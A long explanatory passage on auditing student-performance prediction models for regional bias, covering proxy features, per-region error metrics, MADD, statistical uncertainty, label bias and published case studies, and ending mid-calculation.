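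| Device | Phone or laptop | Some areas may have only mobile internet |
| Course choice | Course section | A section may serve one regional campus |
| Previous school | School name or type | Most pupils live near their school |

Previous school often works almost like a location column. *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions*, a paper on educational data mining (EDM), classes it as demographic information because it strongly indicates students' characteristics. Some categories can be equally revealing even when their names don't make this obvious. Datta and colleagues removed gender from US census data and trained a decision tree to predict income. The tree's first split used relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife".

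For each feature family, the assessor trains the location model twice, once with that family alone and once with everything else. Both results are necessary because families can contain the same information. Suppose the AUC at the invented university is 0.81 with all the features, 0.80 without timing and 0.80 without counts, but 0.62 without either. Removing one of these families barely lowers the AUC because the other can replace it. An assessor who saw only the first three figures might wrongly conclude that neither family reveals much about location.

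### Measuring whether predictions change

To test whether the grade model uses information about region, the assessor keeps the model fixed, alters the features that reveal region and records how each student's prediction changes. Tschantz lists several ways to alter a feature, such as deleting its value, marking it as missing or replacing it with the average. These can give different results, and deletion may stop the model from working. The assessor can also swap one student's values with another's, which is close to the influence measure from Datta and colleagues.

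Swapping any useful feature between students will change predictions, even if the feature is unrelated to region. The assessor can isolate the regional effect by comparing swaps of timing features within each region, which preserve the region's pattern, with swaps across the whole university, which remove it.

Suppose swaps within regions leave each region's average predicted risk of failure unchanged, while swaps across the university lower the average by 4 percentage points for outlying students and raise it by 1 point for capital students. Timing then accounts for 5 points of the gap between the regions. This breakdown is exact only if the model adds up the effects of different features. If the effect of timing depends on the number of clicks, the result depends partly on which other features the assessor alters.

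The assessor should also count how many students cross the threshold for a flag, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Some swaps create impossible records, such as a student with no log-ins and twelve submissions. The model's predictions for these records mean little, so it is better to swap related features together.

Tschantz distinguishes between what a fixed model does with a feature and what the learning algorithm would do without it. Retraining the grade model without the revealing features tests the second. If a regional gap disappears when the assessor alters the timing features but returns after retraining without them, the retrained model is getting similar information from other features.

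### Correlated features

Testing one feature at a time can make an important pair of features look unimportant. Tschantz considers two identical features that both match the label exactly. Ridge regression, which spreads weight across correlated features, can give each a coefficient of 0.5, although either would get a coefficient of 1 on its own. If the features were log-ins and active days, altering log-ins alone would produce only half their combined effect. Lasso regression, which tends to drop redundant features, might use either one and ignore the other, so an assessor who tested only active days could find the full effect or none.

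Removing one feature and retraining would be even more misleading. The model would rely on the other feature instead, and its predictions would stay the same. The assessor could then repeat the test by removing only the other feature, and conclude that neither mattered.

An assessor can make the opposite error when effects cancel. Suppose a model adds a point of risk for every day a student is offline and subtracts a point for every file the student downloads. If students download one extra file for each day they expect to be offline, a poor connection has no net effect on their risk score. Altering either feature alone would still change the predictions, which the assessor could mistake for evidence of regional harm.

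The remedy is to alter correlated features together, but the 27 features in the Philippine grade models have about 134 million possible subsets, too many to test. The detection program by Datta and colleagues examines one expression in the model at a time, and they acknowledge that it can miss many weak proxies that have a strong effect together. A practical compromise is to test whole families of features, with extra tests for families that the location model shows to be interchangeable.

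Hounzinhin and colleagues found a case where removing information from one part of a model left much of that information's effect in place. In the main Eedi experiment, the neural network predicted a success rate 4.8 percentage points lower for pupils eligible for financial support than for other pupils. When the researchers removed the linear signal of eligibility from the network's internal summary of each pupil's past answers, 61% of the predicted gap remained. The network also used the skill tested by the next question, and the two groups encountered different skills. Correcting the final predictions instead left only 3% of the gap but made them less accurate.

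### Evidence from student data

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 try to infer students' location or background from their activity. The Philippine researchers compared their models' results across regions but didn't report testing whether the features could predict region. Hasan and Fritz's 2022 result on gender is still one of the closest precedents.

In a recent study, Hounzinhin and colleagues grouped students in the Open University data by home-area deprivation, among other characteristics. Across the study's three datasets, linear models explained 0.4% to 6% of the variation in group membership. Yet models that predicted students' performance reproduced most of the performance gaps between groups. Students from the most deprived areas averaged 0.048 lower on assessments scored from 0 to 1, and a model without deprivation as an input predicted a gap of 0.047.

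The model could reproduce this gap without inferring where students lived, by carrying forward their scores so far, which were among its inputs. The researchers described each student with only a few measures, such as weekly clicks and average score. A model with dozens of features for timing, devices and courses might reveal more about location, but somebody would have to test that.

### Interpreting positive and negative results

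If the location model performs well on new students, the features reveal region in that population, and deleting the location column is an inadequate safeguard. If altering those features also affects the grade model's predictions differently across regions, the predictions depend on information that reveals region. This dependence isn't necessarily unfair, because a feature that reveals region may also be a mediating variable that predicts grades in its own right. If the predictions don't change, the assessor has no evidence that the current grade model uses the regional information in its inputs, but should repeat the test whenever the university retrains it.

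A negative result is harder to interpret. It may mean that the features contain little information about region, or that the location model used data from too few students or an unsuitable algorithm. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* treats failure to predict a protected attribute as certifying that a dataset can't produce disparate impact. The test uses the balanced error rate, which is the average of the two groups' error rates and equals 50% for random guessing. In the paper's experiments, three types of classifier showed no disparate impact on datasets that had passed the test.

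However, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a classifier can have a high balanced error rate and still have a disparate impact. This can happen when favorable decisions are rare. Suppose the invented university awards 40 scholarships, all to students from the capital. Guessing that winners are from the capital and everyone else is from an outlying region would misclassify 760 of the 800 capital students and none of the outlying ones. The balanced error rate is 47.5%, barely better than random guessing, even though no outlying student received a scholarship.

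Weak capacity also leaves room for a gap in more common decisions. The analysis by Hounzinhin and colleagues implies a limit on the difference between two groups' average predictions, measured in standard deviations of the predictions:

R / √(p₀p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the students, and R² is the largest share of the variation in group membership that the features can explain. For an 80/20 split and an R² of 1%, the limit is 0.25 standard deviations. With normally distributed features, the best location model would have an AUC of only about 0.57. But if the predictions are also normally distributed, a grade model that flags the riskiest 20% of all students could flag about 26% of outlying students and 18.5% of capital students. An assessor therefore has to compare the grade model's results across regions even when the location model performs poorly.

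## Comparing a model's results across regions

To compare regions, an assessor runs the grade model on students outside its training data and calculates the same metrics for each region. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024) describes this as the most common way to evaluate bias in learning analytics. The result can depend on the metric, because a model may perform almost equally well in two regions on one metric and very differently on another.

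### Counting the errors

Suppose the invented university has a model that predicts which students will fail a course. The table compares its flags with what happened.

| Region | Flagged, failed | Flagged, passed | Not flagged, failed | Not flagged, passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital | 120 | 30 | 40 | 610 | 800 |
| Outlying | 42 | 28 | 18 | 112 | 200 |

Four metrics follow from these counts.

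| Metric | Calculation | Capital | Outlying |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Flag rate | Flagged students ÷ all students | 150/800 = 18.75% | 70/200 = 35% |
| Recall | Flagged students who fail ÷ all who fail | 120/160 = 75% | 42/60 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | Flagged students who pass ÷ all who pass | 30/640 = 4.7% | 28/140 = 20% |
| Precision | Flagged students who fail ÷ all flagged | 120/150 = 80% | 42/70 = 60% |

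Recall is similar in the two regions, but the model is over four times as likely to flag a passing student from the outlying region as one from the capital. The gap in flag rates is harder to interpret because a larger share of outlying students fail (30% against 20%), so even a perfect model would flag a larger share of them. The number of students this model flags is 10 above the number who fail in the outlying region and 10 below it in the capital.

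Part of the gap in false-positive rates also follows from the failure rates. If f is the share of students who fail, then

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × f/(1 − f)

If the model had the same recall and precision in the outlying region as in the capital, its false-positive rate there would still be 8%, against 4.7% in the capital. The actual rate in the outlying region is 12 points higher than that because precision is lower there, though lower recall slightly offsets the effect. When student failure rates differ between regions, an imperfect model that correctly flags any failing students can't have equal recall, precision and false-positive rates in both. The university therefore has to decide which metric matters most, preferably before it sees the results.

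The counts are only reliable if nobody has acted on the flags. If a flagged student would have failed but passes with an advisor's help, the table records a false positive. The model could then appear less accurate in a region with excellent advisors. It is safer to use predictions from a term when staff didn't see them.

### Matching the metric to the use

If advisors offer help to every flagged student, the assessor should look first at recall, because the students the model misses lose the most. The model misses 25% of failing students in the capital and 30% in the outlying region. False positives still matter because an unnecessary intervention can cause stress and stigma, as McConvey and colleagues point out.

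Precision matters more when help is scarce. If the university gave a tutoring place to each flagged student, 28 of the outlying region's 70 places would go to students who would have passed anyway, and 58 failing students across the university would get no place.

For investigations and penalties, the main metric is the false-positive rate. If the university suspended the grants of flagged students, one in five students from outlying areas who were going to pass would lose their grants, compared with about one in 21 in the capital. The same rates would apply if the university refused scholarships to flagged applicants.

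The flag rate measures how often each region's students experience whatever the flag triggers, though it doesn't measure errors. It is also useful when the recorded outcomes may be unreliable. Verger, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, recommend comparing error rates when the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, and comparing only the predictions when historical bias may have affected those outcomes. Suppose teachers in the outlying region mark too harshly and the model learns to predict their marks. Its recall and false-positive rate could look excellent, because the assessor would be checking the predictions against the same harsh marks.

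### Calibration and AUC

A model is well calibrated for a region if about 60% of the students there with a predicted risk of 60% go on to fail, and similarly for other predictions. At the invented university, 90 capital students and 40 outlying students have predicted risks between 50% and 75%. Of these, 66 capital students (73%) and 18 outlying students (45%) fail. An advisor who gives a capital student and an outlying student equal priority because both have a predicted risk of 60% would underestimate the capital student's risk and overestimate the outlying student's. Calibration matters most when staff see the predicted probability or rank students from several regions in one list.

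AUC for a region is the chance that a randomly chosen failing student has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen passing student from the same region. It depends only on how the model ranks students within the region. Adding 10 percentage points to the predicted risk of every student in an outlying region would leave that region's AUC unchanged but could push many more of its students over the threshold.

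The same threshold can produce very different error rates in two regions, even when the model's AUC is the same in both. Suppose the AUC is 0.75 in the capital and in an outlying region, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread for passing and failing students. A threshold that flags 10% of passing students in the capital will flag 37% of failing students there. If all scores in the outlying region are half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold will flag 22% of passing students and 57% of failing students in that region.

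Comparisons between students from different regions would also be skewed. A failing outlying student would rank above a passing capital student 85% of the time, but a failing capital student would rank above a passing outlying student only 63% of the time. A university that gives tutoring to the highest-risk students relies on these comparisons, but calculating AUC separately for each region doesn't test them.

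A high overall score can also distract from how a model performs at the threshold that triggers alerts. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a model that helps a Latin American country decide which children may need protection. The model's overall score of 0.94 gave no information about its performance at that threshold. The auditors warn that a caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" may wrongly give low priority to a child it hasn't flagged.

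### Comparing whole distributions with MADD

In *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, Verger, Lallé and colleagues proposed a metric that compares all of a model's predicted probabilities, without using a threshold or the actual outcomes. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal bins and calculates the share of each group's predictions in each bin. The Model Absolute Density Distance, or MADD, is the sum of the differences:

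MADD = Σₖ |d₀ₖ − d₁ₖ|

Here d₀ₖ and d₁ₖ are the two groups' shares in bin k. MADD is 0 if the groups have the same shares in every bin and 2 if they have no bin in common. The table shows the calculation with four bins for the invented university.

| Predicted risk | Capital | Outlying | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–25% | 480 (60%) | 80 (40%) | 0.2000 |
| 25–50% | 170 (21.25%) | 50 (25%) | 0.0375 |
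| 50–75% | 90 (11.25%) | 40 (20%) | 0.0875 |
| 75–100% | 60 (7.5%) | 30 (15%) | 0.0750 |
| MADD | | | 0.4000 |

The gap in flag rates is at most half of MADD at any threshold that falls between two bins. In this example, that limit is 20 percentage points. The gap is 16.25 points at a threshold of 50% and reaches the limit at 25%.

Four bins are too few in practice. In simulations with two known distributions, Verger and colleagues found that the error in MADD grew quickly with fewer than about 10 bins. Their software tries many bin widths and looks for a range over which the result is stable. The error was also smaller with more students. With two equal groups, it averaged 0.08 for 403 students in total and 0.028 for 2,981.

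A MADD of 0 isn't always desirable. A perfect model would give every failing student a risk of 1 and every passing student a risk of 0. Its MADD at the invented university would be 0.2 because more outlying students fail. A model that gave everyone the same risk would have a MADD of 0 and be useless. The 2024 paper recommends using a metric based on actual outcomes when a difference between the groups' predictions is acceptable.

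MADD can reveal differences that other metrics miss. The original paper compared it with ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, which plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Verger and colleagues trained four types of model to predict whether Open University students would pass, then compared students from more and less deprived areas. In a social-science course, logistic regression had an ABROCA of only 0.03 but a MADD of 1.85, so the two groups' predictions hardly overlapped. A decision tree had the same ABROCA but a MADD of 0.85. Area deprivation was one of the models' inputs, so these results don't show what happens when a university leaves location out.

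### Uncertainty in small groups

The invented model's 70% recall in the outlying region comes from only 60 failing students. A rough 95% interval is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 60)

or 58% to 82%. The interval for the capital's 75% recall is narrower, at 68% to 82%, because 160 students failed there. For the difference between them, the interval runs from 18 points worse in the outlying region to 8 points better. The assessor can't tell from this data which region has the higher recall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, the university would need about 1,250 failing students from each region.

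In the same data, the evidence for a gap in false positives is much clearer. The 15-point gap has an interval of about 9 to 22 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A report on this model should therefore describe the false-positive gap as established and the recall gap as uncertain.

The rough formula is unreliable when numbers are very small. If a region has three failing students and the model flags all three, recall is 100% and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. An exact calculation gives an interval of 29% to 100%.

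Gaps in AUC are also hard to detect. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with a known AUC gap and tested whether ABROCA could detect it. The test shuffles the group labels many times, recalculates ABROCA each time and checks whether the original value is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. With 500 observations in each group, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only for gaps of at least 0.1. Even 2,000 observations in total were far too few to reliably detect a gap of 0.05 or less. When one group supplied 90% of the data, the chance of detecting a 0.1 gap was low even with 2,000 observations.

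An assessor can use a similar shuffling test for other metrics. A test of a recall gap should shuffle the region labels only among students who failed, because recall depends only on them. If each student has several rows in the data, all of those rows should get the same shuffled label. Treating the rows as separate students would make the results look too certain. With 35 rows per student and a correlation of 0.2 between rows from the same student, an average over 4,900 rows is only about as precise as one over 630 independent rows.

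### The Philippine grade models

Few studies have compared a model's results across regions of one country. For their 2024 study of the Philippine university, Švábenský and colleagues collected 48.7 million log records from 5,986 students over three semesters. The records came from Canvas, the university's learning management system, and covered courses from philosophy to engineering.

The researchers calculated 27 features for each of 211,945 grades, using only what the student had done in that course before receiving the grade. The features included the number of quizzes submitted and the number of forum posts with at least 100 characters. Grades below the average of 72.1% were labeled unsuccessful, so a student with 70% on a quiz counted as unsuccessful. This label applied to 36.1% of grades. The models predicted below-average grades on individual pieces of work rather than who would fail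 a course.

The researchers trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), XGBoost (which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors), logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours. They divided the students into ten parts, trained each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until every student had been in a test set. They left location out of the features and used it only to compare the results.

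The random forest performed best. The table gives its results, averaged over the ten test sets. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for below-average grades and other grades, weighting each by how common it is.

| Group | Students | AUC | Weighted F1 | MADD against all other students |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital region | 4,816 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
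| Luzon outside the capital | 580 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Mindanao | 138 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Visayas | 131 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Abroad | 49 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The other four models were less accurate, with overall AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73, but each model's AUC differed by no more than 0.04 between groups. MADD was always highest for students abroad, which the researchers attributed to the small size of that group.

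Švábenský and colleagues had expected the country's unequal internet access to affect the predictions. They reported no evidence of unfairness against any group and called for larger studies in other settings.

### How strong is the Philippine result?

The AUC estimates are more precise than the group sizes suggest. For Mindanao, AUC had a standard deviation of 0.04 across the ten test sets, so the average of 0.76 is uncertain by about 0.03 in either direction. The random forest is therefore unlikely to rank students much better in one region than in another, at least among students like these. The evidence is weakest for students abroad, because each test set contained only about five of them.

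The researchers judged the models fair partly because their MADD values were much closer to 0 than to 2, but a value of 2 would mean that the groups had no predictions in common. Half of MADD is a more useful guide because it is the largest possible gap in flag rates. The gap could be up to 7 percentage points between the capital and everyone else, and up to 15.5 points for Mindanao or the Visayas. A gap of 15.5 points would be almost as large as the one at the invented university.

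The real gaps were probably smaller, because chance raises MADD in small groups. If two groups have the same underlying distribution, spread evenly over m bins, then the expected MADD is roughly

√[2(m − 1)/π × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁)]

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of predictions in each group. Assume 100 bins, close to the number in the original MADD paper, and about 35 independent predictions per student. Chance alone would then give a MADD of about 0.15 for the capital, 0.19 for Luzon, 0.36 for Mindanao, 0.37 for the Visayas and 0.60 for students abroad. The reported values follow the same pattern and are all slightly lower. Correlation between a student's predictions would raise the expected values, and an uneven spread over the bins would lower them.

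This supports the researchers' explanation for the high value abroad. The MADD results show no clear sign of a regional difference, but a real one could go undetected. On the same assumptions, a true MADD of 0.15, enough for a 7-point gap in flag rates, would raise the expected value for Mindanao only from 0.36 to about 0.38.

The study doesn't report recall, false-positive rates, precision or calibration for each region. Regions with equal AUCs can still differ on these metrics, and weighted F1 combines errors on strong and weak grades. The researchers found similar distributions of grades in each group, which makes large differences in error rates less likely when AUC and the predictions are similar. They could calculate the missing metrics from the predictions they already have. They have published their code for others to use, but the university's rules prevent them from sharing the data.

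The study also didn't test whether region can be inferred from the 27 features, so a university that reuses the method can't rule out that a retrained model would use regional information.

Selection also limits the result, because everyone in the study had already won a place at one university and was taking its online courses. Students whose connections were too poor for online study may have taken leave and never appeared in the data. The groups are also valid only if a student's location during lockdown indicates their regional background. The findings are good evidence that these models ranked grades about equally well across broad regions during lockdown, but they give little information about students who attend in person or about differences within the Visayas or Mindanao.

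### Emotion detectors in US schools

In *Population validity for educational data mining models*, Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014) studied models that infer school pupils' emotions, such as boredom or confusion, from their activity in educational software. The pupils came from urban, suburban and rural areas in two US states. Models trained on one of these populations failed to generalise to the others, and their performance differed significantly from that of a model trained on all the pupils.

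This doesn't contradict the Philippine result, because the emotion study tested a model on a population missing from its training data, while the Philippine researchers trained on students from all regions together. The tasks and ages also differed. A bored pupil may behave differently in different schools, while a student who submits little work is likely to get weak grades anywhere.

A university with campuses in several regions can train one model on all its students and compare the results by region, then train another on students in the capital alone and test it on the other regions. The second test matters most if the university plans to open a new campus or buys a model trained on another institution's students. In the Philippine data, the two tests might give similar results because most of the students were in the capital.

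### Regional audits from 2025 and 2026

*Using explainable AI to diagnose institutional inequality in student dropout* (Phung, 2026), the most directly relevant recent study, reports a large regional gap among students at a university in Vietnam's northern mountains. The manuscript version covers 2,680 information technology and engineering students, 22.5% of whom dropped out. A logistic regression model predicted dropout from 18 features of students' academic records, without using their ethnicity or region. The table gives the average predicted risk and the share of dropouts that the model never flagged.

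| Group | Students | Average predicted risk | Dropouts never flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Urban, ethnic majority | 1,024 | 23% | 18% |
| Urban, ethnic minority | 318 | 27% | 22% |
| Rural, ethnic majority | 876 | 31% | 26% |
| Rural, ethnic minority | 462 | 38% | 33% |

This design usefully separates region from ethnicity. The model missed a larger share of rural dropouts than urban dropouts, by 8 percentage points among ethnic-majority students and 11 points among minority students.

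However, the manuscript has several problems that make these figures unreliable:

- The four groups add up to all 2,680 students, although the study set aside only 15% of them for testing. The results therefore appear to include students used to train the model.
- The cells for the models' AUC contain the placeholder "[fill]", so readers can't tell how well the models predicted dropout.
- The manuscript reports p < 0.01 for a finding that two models ranked the four groups in the same order. Four groups can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04.
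- The average predicted risk across all students works out at about 29%, well above the actual dropout rate of 22.5%. Training gave extra weight to dropouts, which would have this effect.

The group with the highest average predicted risk has the most missed dropouts, which is also unusual. At a single threshold, a group with higher predicted risks would normally have fewer. The model could produce this result if it gave high risks to many rural minority students who stayed and low risks to many who left. The manuscript doesn't give each group's actual dropout rate and false-positive rate, which are needed to check this.

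Restricting the analysis to the test data would leave about 69 rural minority students. If 20 of them dropped out, the 33% figure would have a rough interval of 12% to 54%. The abstract of the article published in *AI & Society* in April 2026 also includes the finding that the model was less likely to flag rural and minority students, but it gives no numbers. The study is a reason to check for missed rural dropouts elsewhere, but an assessor shouldn't use its percentages to estimate the likely size of the gap.

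Other recent work suggests that the same features can have different predictive value in urban and rural areas. *Academic resilience in the Latin America region post COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) built separate models for urban and rural schools to predict which disadvantaged pupils do well. The two models' rankings of feature importance had a correlation of 0.79 under one definition of success and 0.61 under another that took account of family and school wealth. Under the second definition, three of the five most important features in rural schools concerned the family, compared with one in urban schools. These differences are a good reason to measure a shared model's errors in rural schools, though they don't show that it would make more errors there.

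School averages can also suggest a gap without identifying which pupils it affects. *Scalable Early Childhood Reading Performance Prediction* (2024) found that a model predicted reading performance better in US schools with fewer pupils eligible for free or reduced-price lunches. To protect confidentiality, the researchers used only school-level eligibility figures, so they could not tell whether the model was less accurate for poor pupils everywhere or for all pupils in poorer schools.

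A regional gap can change direction over time. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh* (2026) tested a health model on children held out from its original data and on surveys from 2018 and 2022. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of stunted children and the share of other children classified correctly, was higher for urban children in the original data but higher for rural children in both later surveys. An assessor using only the original data would have concluded that the model worked less well for rural children.

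## Separating predictive signal from the effect of location

The invented university's model flags 35% of outlying students and 18.75% of capital students, a gap of 16.25 percentage points. Part of that gap may come from differences the university wants to detect, such as more outlying students having fallen behind. Another part may come from power cuts, slow connections or the way teachers mark students whose video calls drop. An assessor can estimate some of these parts from the data, but estimating others requires knowing how the courses work.

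### Proxy and mediating variables

Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a feature can link background to an outcome. A mediating variable depends on background but also predicts the outcome in its own right, so it still helps predict it among students with the same background. A proxy variable predicts the outcome only because background does. Their example of a pure proxy is cheese that the US government once gave to poor families. If every poor student receives the cheese and nobody else does, a dropout model that uses cheese instead of poverty will make the same predictions, but cheese can't help predict which poor students will drop out because they all receive it.

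Most features are harder to classify. Some US school administrators punish Black students more often than white students for the same behaviour, so a count of disciplinary incidents partly reflects race. Baker and colleagues still class the count as a mediating variable, because it also reflects behaviour that plausibly leads to dropout and that a school can act on. They consider police stop-and-frisk records of people who had committed no crime to be more of a proxy when a model uses them to predict violent crime. Being stopped and frisked might itself affect later behaviour, but its link with race is extremely strong.

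The basic check for location is to compare students within each region. Suppose a university counts the assignments each student missed in the first weeks and compares the counts with the final results.

| Region | Early missed assignments | Students | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital | Many | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Capital | Few | 600 | 50 | 8% |
| Outlying | Many | 80 | 40 | 50% |
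| Outlying | Few | 120 | 20 | 17% |

Students who missed many assignments failed more often in both regions, so missed assignments are not a pure proxy for region. But this comparison can't prove that they are a mediating variable, which *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law-journal article, describes as one that transmits causation. A cause that varies within regions, such as connection quality, could produce the same pattern even if missed assignments did not contribute to failure.

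Three hypothetical cases show how the distinction works on LMS data.

### Missed deadlines after an outage

Suppose 30 of the 80 outlying students with many missed assignments missed them only because storms cut their power. Six of those 30 fail (20%), compared with 34 of the other 50 (68%). The 20% rate is close to the 17% rate for outlying students who missed few assignments.

The missed-deadline column therefore combines two kinds of information, and the model uses only the total. Deadlines missed because of an outage mainly indicate where the student was, while those missed for other reasons strongly predict failure. If the model flags 20 of the 30 students and 15 of those 20 pass, outages account for more than half of the region's 28 false positives.

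A student without power for two weeks may fall behind and never catch up. If 20 of the 30 students had failed, the missed deadlines would be a useful warning even though a storm caused them. To check whether deadlines missed during an outage predict failure, the assessor needs outage dates from the power or network company, matched to each student's deadlines. The groups will often be small, so the failure rate will be uncertain. With 6 failures among 30 students, its 95% interval runs from 8% to 39%.

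### Log-in hour across time zones

Suppose a university in Jakarta records every log-in in Jakarta time. A student in Jayapura, in the Indonesian province of Papua, is two hours ahead. If she logs in at 6 a.m. before work, the log shows 4 a.m. Most of the university's students live near Jakarta, where those who log in between midnight and 5 a.m. tend to get worse grades, so the model lowers her predicted grade. The model also fails to lower the predicted grade of a student in Jayapura who is still working at 1 a.m., because the log shows 11 p.m.

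When times are recorded in a single time zone, the recorded hour is the student's local hour plus an offset that depends only on location. The local hour could be a mediating variable, because tired students may do worse, but the offset is purely a proxy for location. Comparing students within Papua wouldn't reveal this problem, since they all have the same offset and the recorded hour could still predict their grades through the local hour. Converting each time to the student's own time zone, which a browser can usually report, removes the offset.

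Even the local hour may reveal a student's region, for example if students in one region share laptops and can use them only at night. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes adjusting such a feature instead of dropping it or keeping it unchanged. The method first tests whether particular values of the feature reveal a person's group, as 4 a.m. log-ins might if they came almost entirely from Papua. It then learns an adjustment that reduces what the feature reveals about the group. In the paper's experiments, the adjusted features kept their predictive signal.

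### Participation marks and dropped calls

Suppose participation in live video classes is worth 10% of a course grade, and the pass mark is 60. A student earns 54 of the 90 marks for other work and would normally get 8 for participation, a total of 62. Her calls keep dropping, so the lecturer gives her 4, and she fails with 58.

Here the problem is in the label rather than a feature. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one the university cares about, in this case whether the student learned the material. A model that predicts a student will fail can therefore match the records even if she learned the material.

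Suppose 15 of the 60 students in the outlying region who failed did so only because of dropped calls, and the model flagged 12 of those 15. The table compares the model's results for the region before and after correcting the 15 grades.

| Metric | Recorded grades | Corrected grades |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students who fail | 60 | 45 |
| Recall | 42/60 = 70% | 30/45 = 67% |
| False-positive rate | 28/140 = 20% | 40/155 = 26% |
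| Precision | 42/70 = 60% | 30/70 = 43% |

Testing a model's accuracy against the recorded grades cannot expose this bias, just as it cannot expose the harsh marking described earlier. A model that got better at predicting whose calls would drop would even score higher. The assessor needs other evidence, which the university could provide by recalculating grades without participation, comparing participation marks with call records, or having a second teacher mark a sample of exams with the names removed.

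Baker and colleagues describe a possible real case, in which a paper at an early learning-analytics conference reported that a demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. In the question period, its authors said the variable was race. Students from a historically disadvantaged group got lower course grades than others with the same assignment grades and participation. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model had encoded instructors' biased decisions. An unmeasured difference in exam results might also explain the gap, and the model's accuracy would improve under either explanation.

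### How much a biased label matters

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the effect of label bias by adding it to training data. They used seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical images, none of them about students. They changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels, such as "high income", to negative, then tested the trained models on data with the original labels.

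The table gives three of their results. The gap is the difference between the groups' recall for positive cases. The second column is the AUC of a model that predicts group membership from the other inputs, like the location model described earlier.

| Data and groups | AUC for group | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest images, by gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
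| Income, by gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Employment, by ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Label bias did the most harm where the inputs revealed the group, and removing the most revealing features weakened the effect. Success in predicting location from the inputs is therefore more serious if dropped calls or harsh marking have affected the labels, because the grade model can use the same information to reproduce the bias.

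Adding more students from a disadvantaged region to the training data may not reduce the gap between groups. In most of the datasets, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data had little effect on the gap. When 20% of the labels were changed, removing the group reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons, though most of the reductions were smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates.

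A university has no copy of its data with the bias removed. Ceccon and colleagues suggest comparing how well a model separates good and bad outcomes within each group and between the groups, since wrong labels should make the disadvantaged group's outcomes harder to predict. This comparison can give a useful warning, but it could miss marks lost to dropped calls. If students with bad connections also have many short sessions in the log, a model can predict their lost marks from those sessions and still separate the recorded outcomes well.

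Label bias can also make an extra feature harmful. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, because police there make more arrests for the same behaviour. If neighbourhood has little effect on offending, adding it to a model will improve predictions of arrest but worsen predictions of crime.

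The same can happen with region and grades. Suppose students in both regions have an average knowledge score of 70, and a student's score on the next test tends to move halfway towards that average. Dropped calls take 5 marks off the recorded score of each student in the outlying region. Two students have a recorded score of 60 on the first test.

| Student | Knowledge at first test | Expected knowledge at second test | Expected recorded score |
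|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Capital | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| Outlying | 65 | 67.5 | 62.5 |

A model that includes region will correctly predict a lower recorded score for the outlying student, who knows more. Without region, it would predict a score between 62.5 and 65 for both students, which is closer to what the outlying student knows. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general rule for models that are linear in the extra feature. Leaving that feature out improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people alike on the other features, it correlates with the recorded and true outcomes in opposite directions.

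The researchers tested the idea on health data that included a better label. One model predicted patients' medical costs from 150 inputs, and a simpler one used 128, without past costs or demographics. At every programme size, the simpler model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also selected more Black patients. If no better label exists, they suggest collecting one for a small sample or simulating the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions.

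### Explained and unexplained differences

If the assessor has reason to trust the label, they should next estimate how much of the gap in flag rates follows from a feature such as missed assignments. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011) propose a way to divide a gap into explained and unexplained parts in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*. They develop the method in a journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*.

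One example is an imaginary university that admits 41% of men and 19% of women. Most of the women apply to medicine, which accepts a smaller share of both men and women than computer science. The choice of programme explains 12 percentage points of the 22-point gap, and the other 10 arise because each programme accepts men at a higher rate than women.

For the invented university, the formula is

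explained difference = Σᵢ [P(i | outlying) − P(i | capital)] × Fᵢ

Here P(i | outlying) is the share of outlying students in category i, and Fᵢ is the simple average of the two regions' flag rates in that category. The two categories are students with many early missed assignments and students with few.

| Missed assignments | Capital students | Capital flagged | Outlying students | Outlying flagged | Average flag rate |
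|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Many | 200 (25%) | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) | 52 (65%) | 62.5% |
| Few | 600 (75%) | 30 (5%) | 120 (60%) | 18 (15%) | 10% |

The explained difference is

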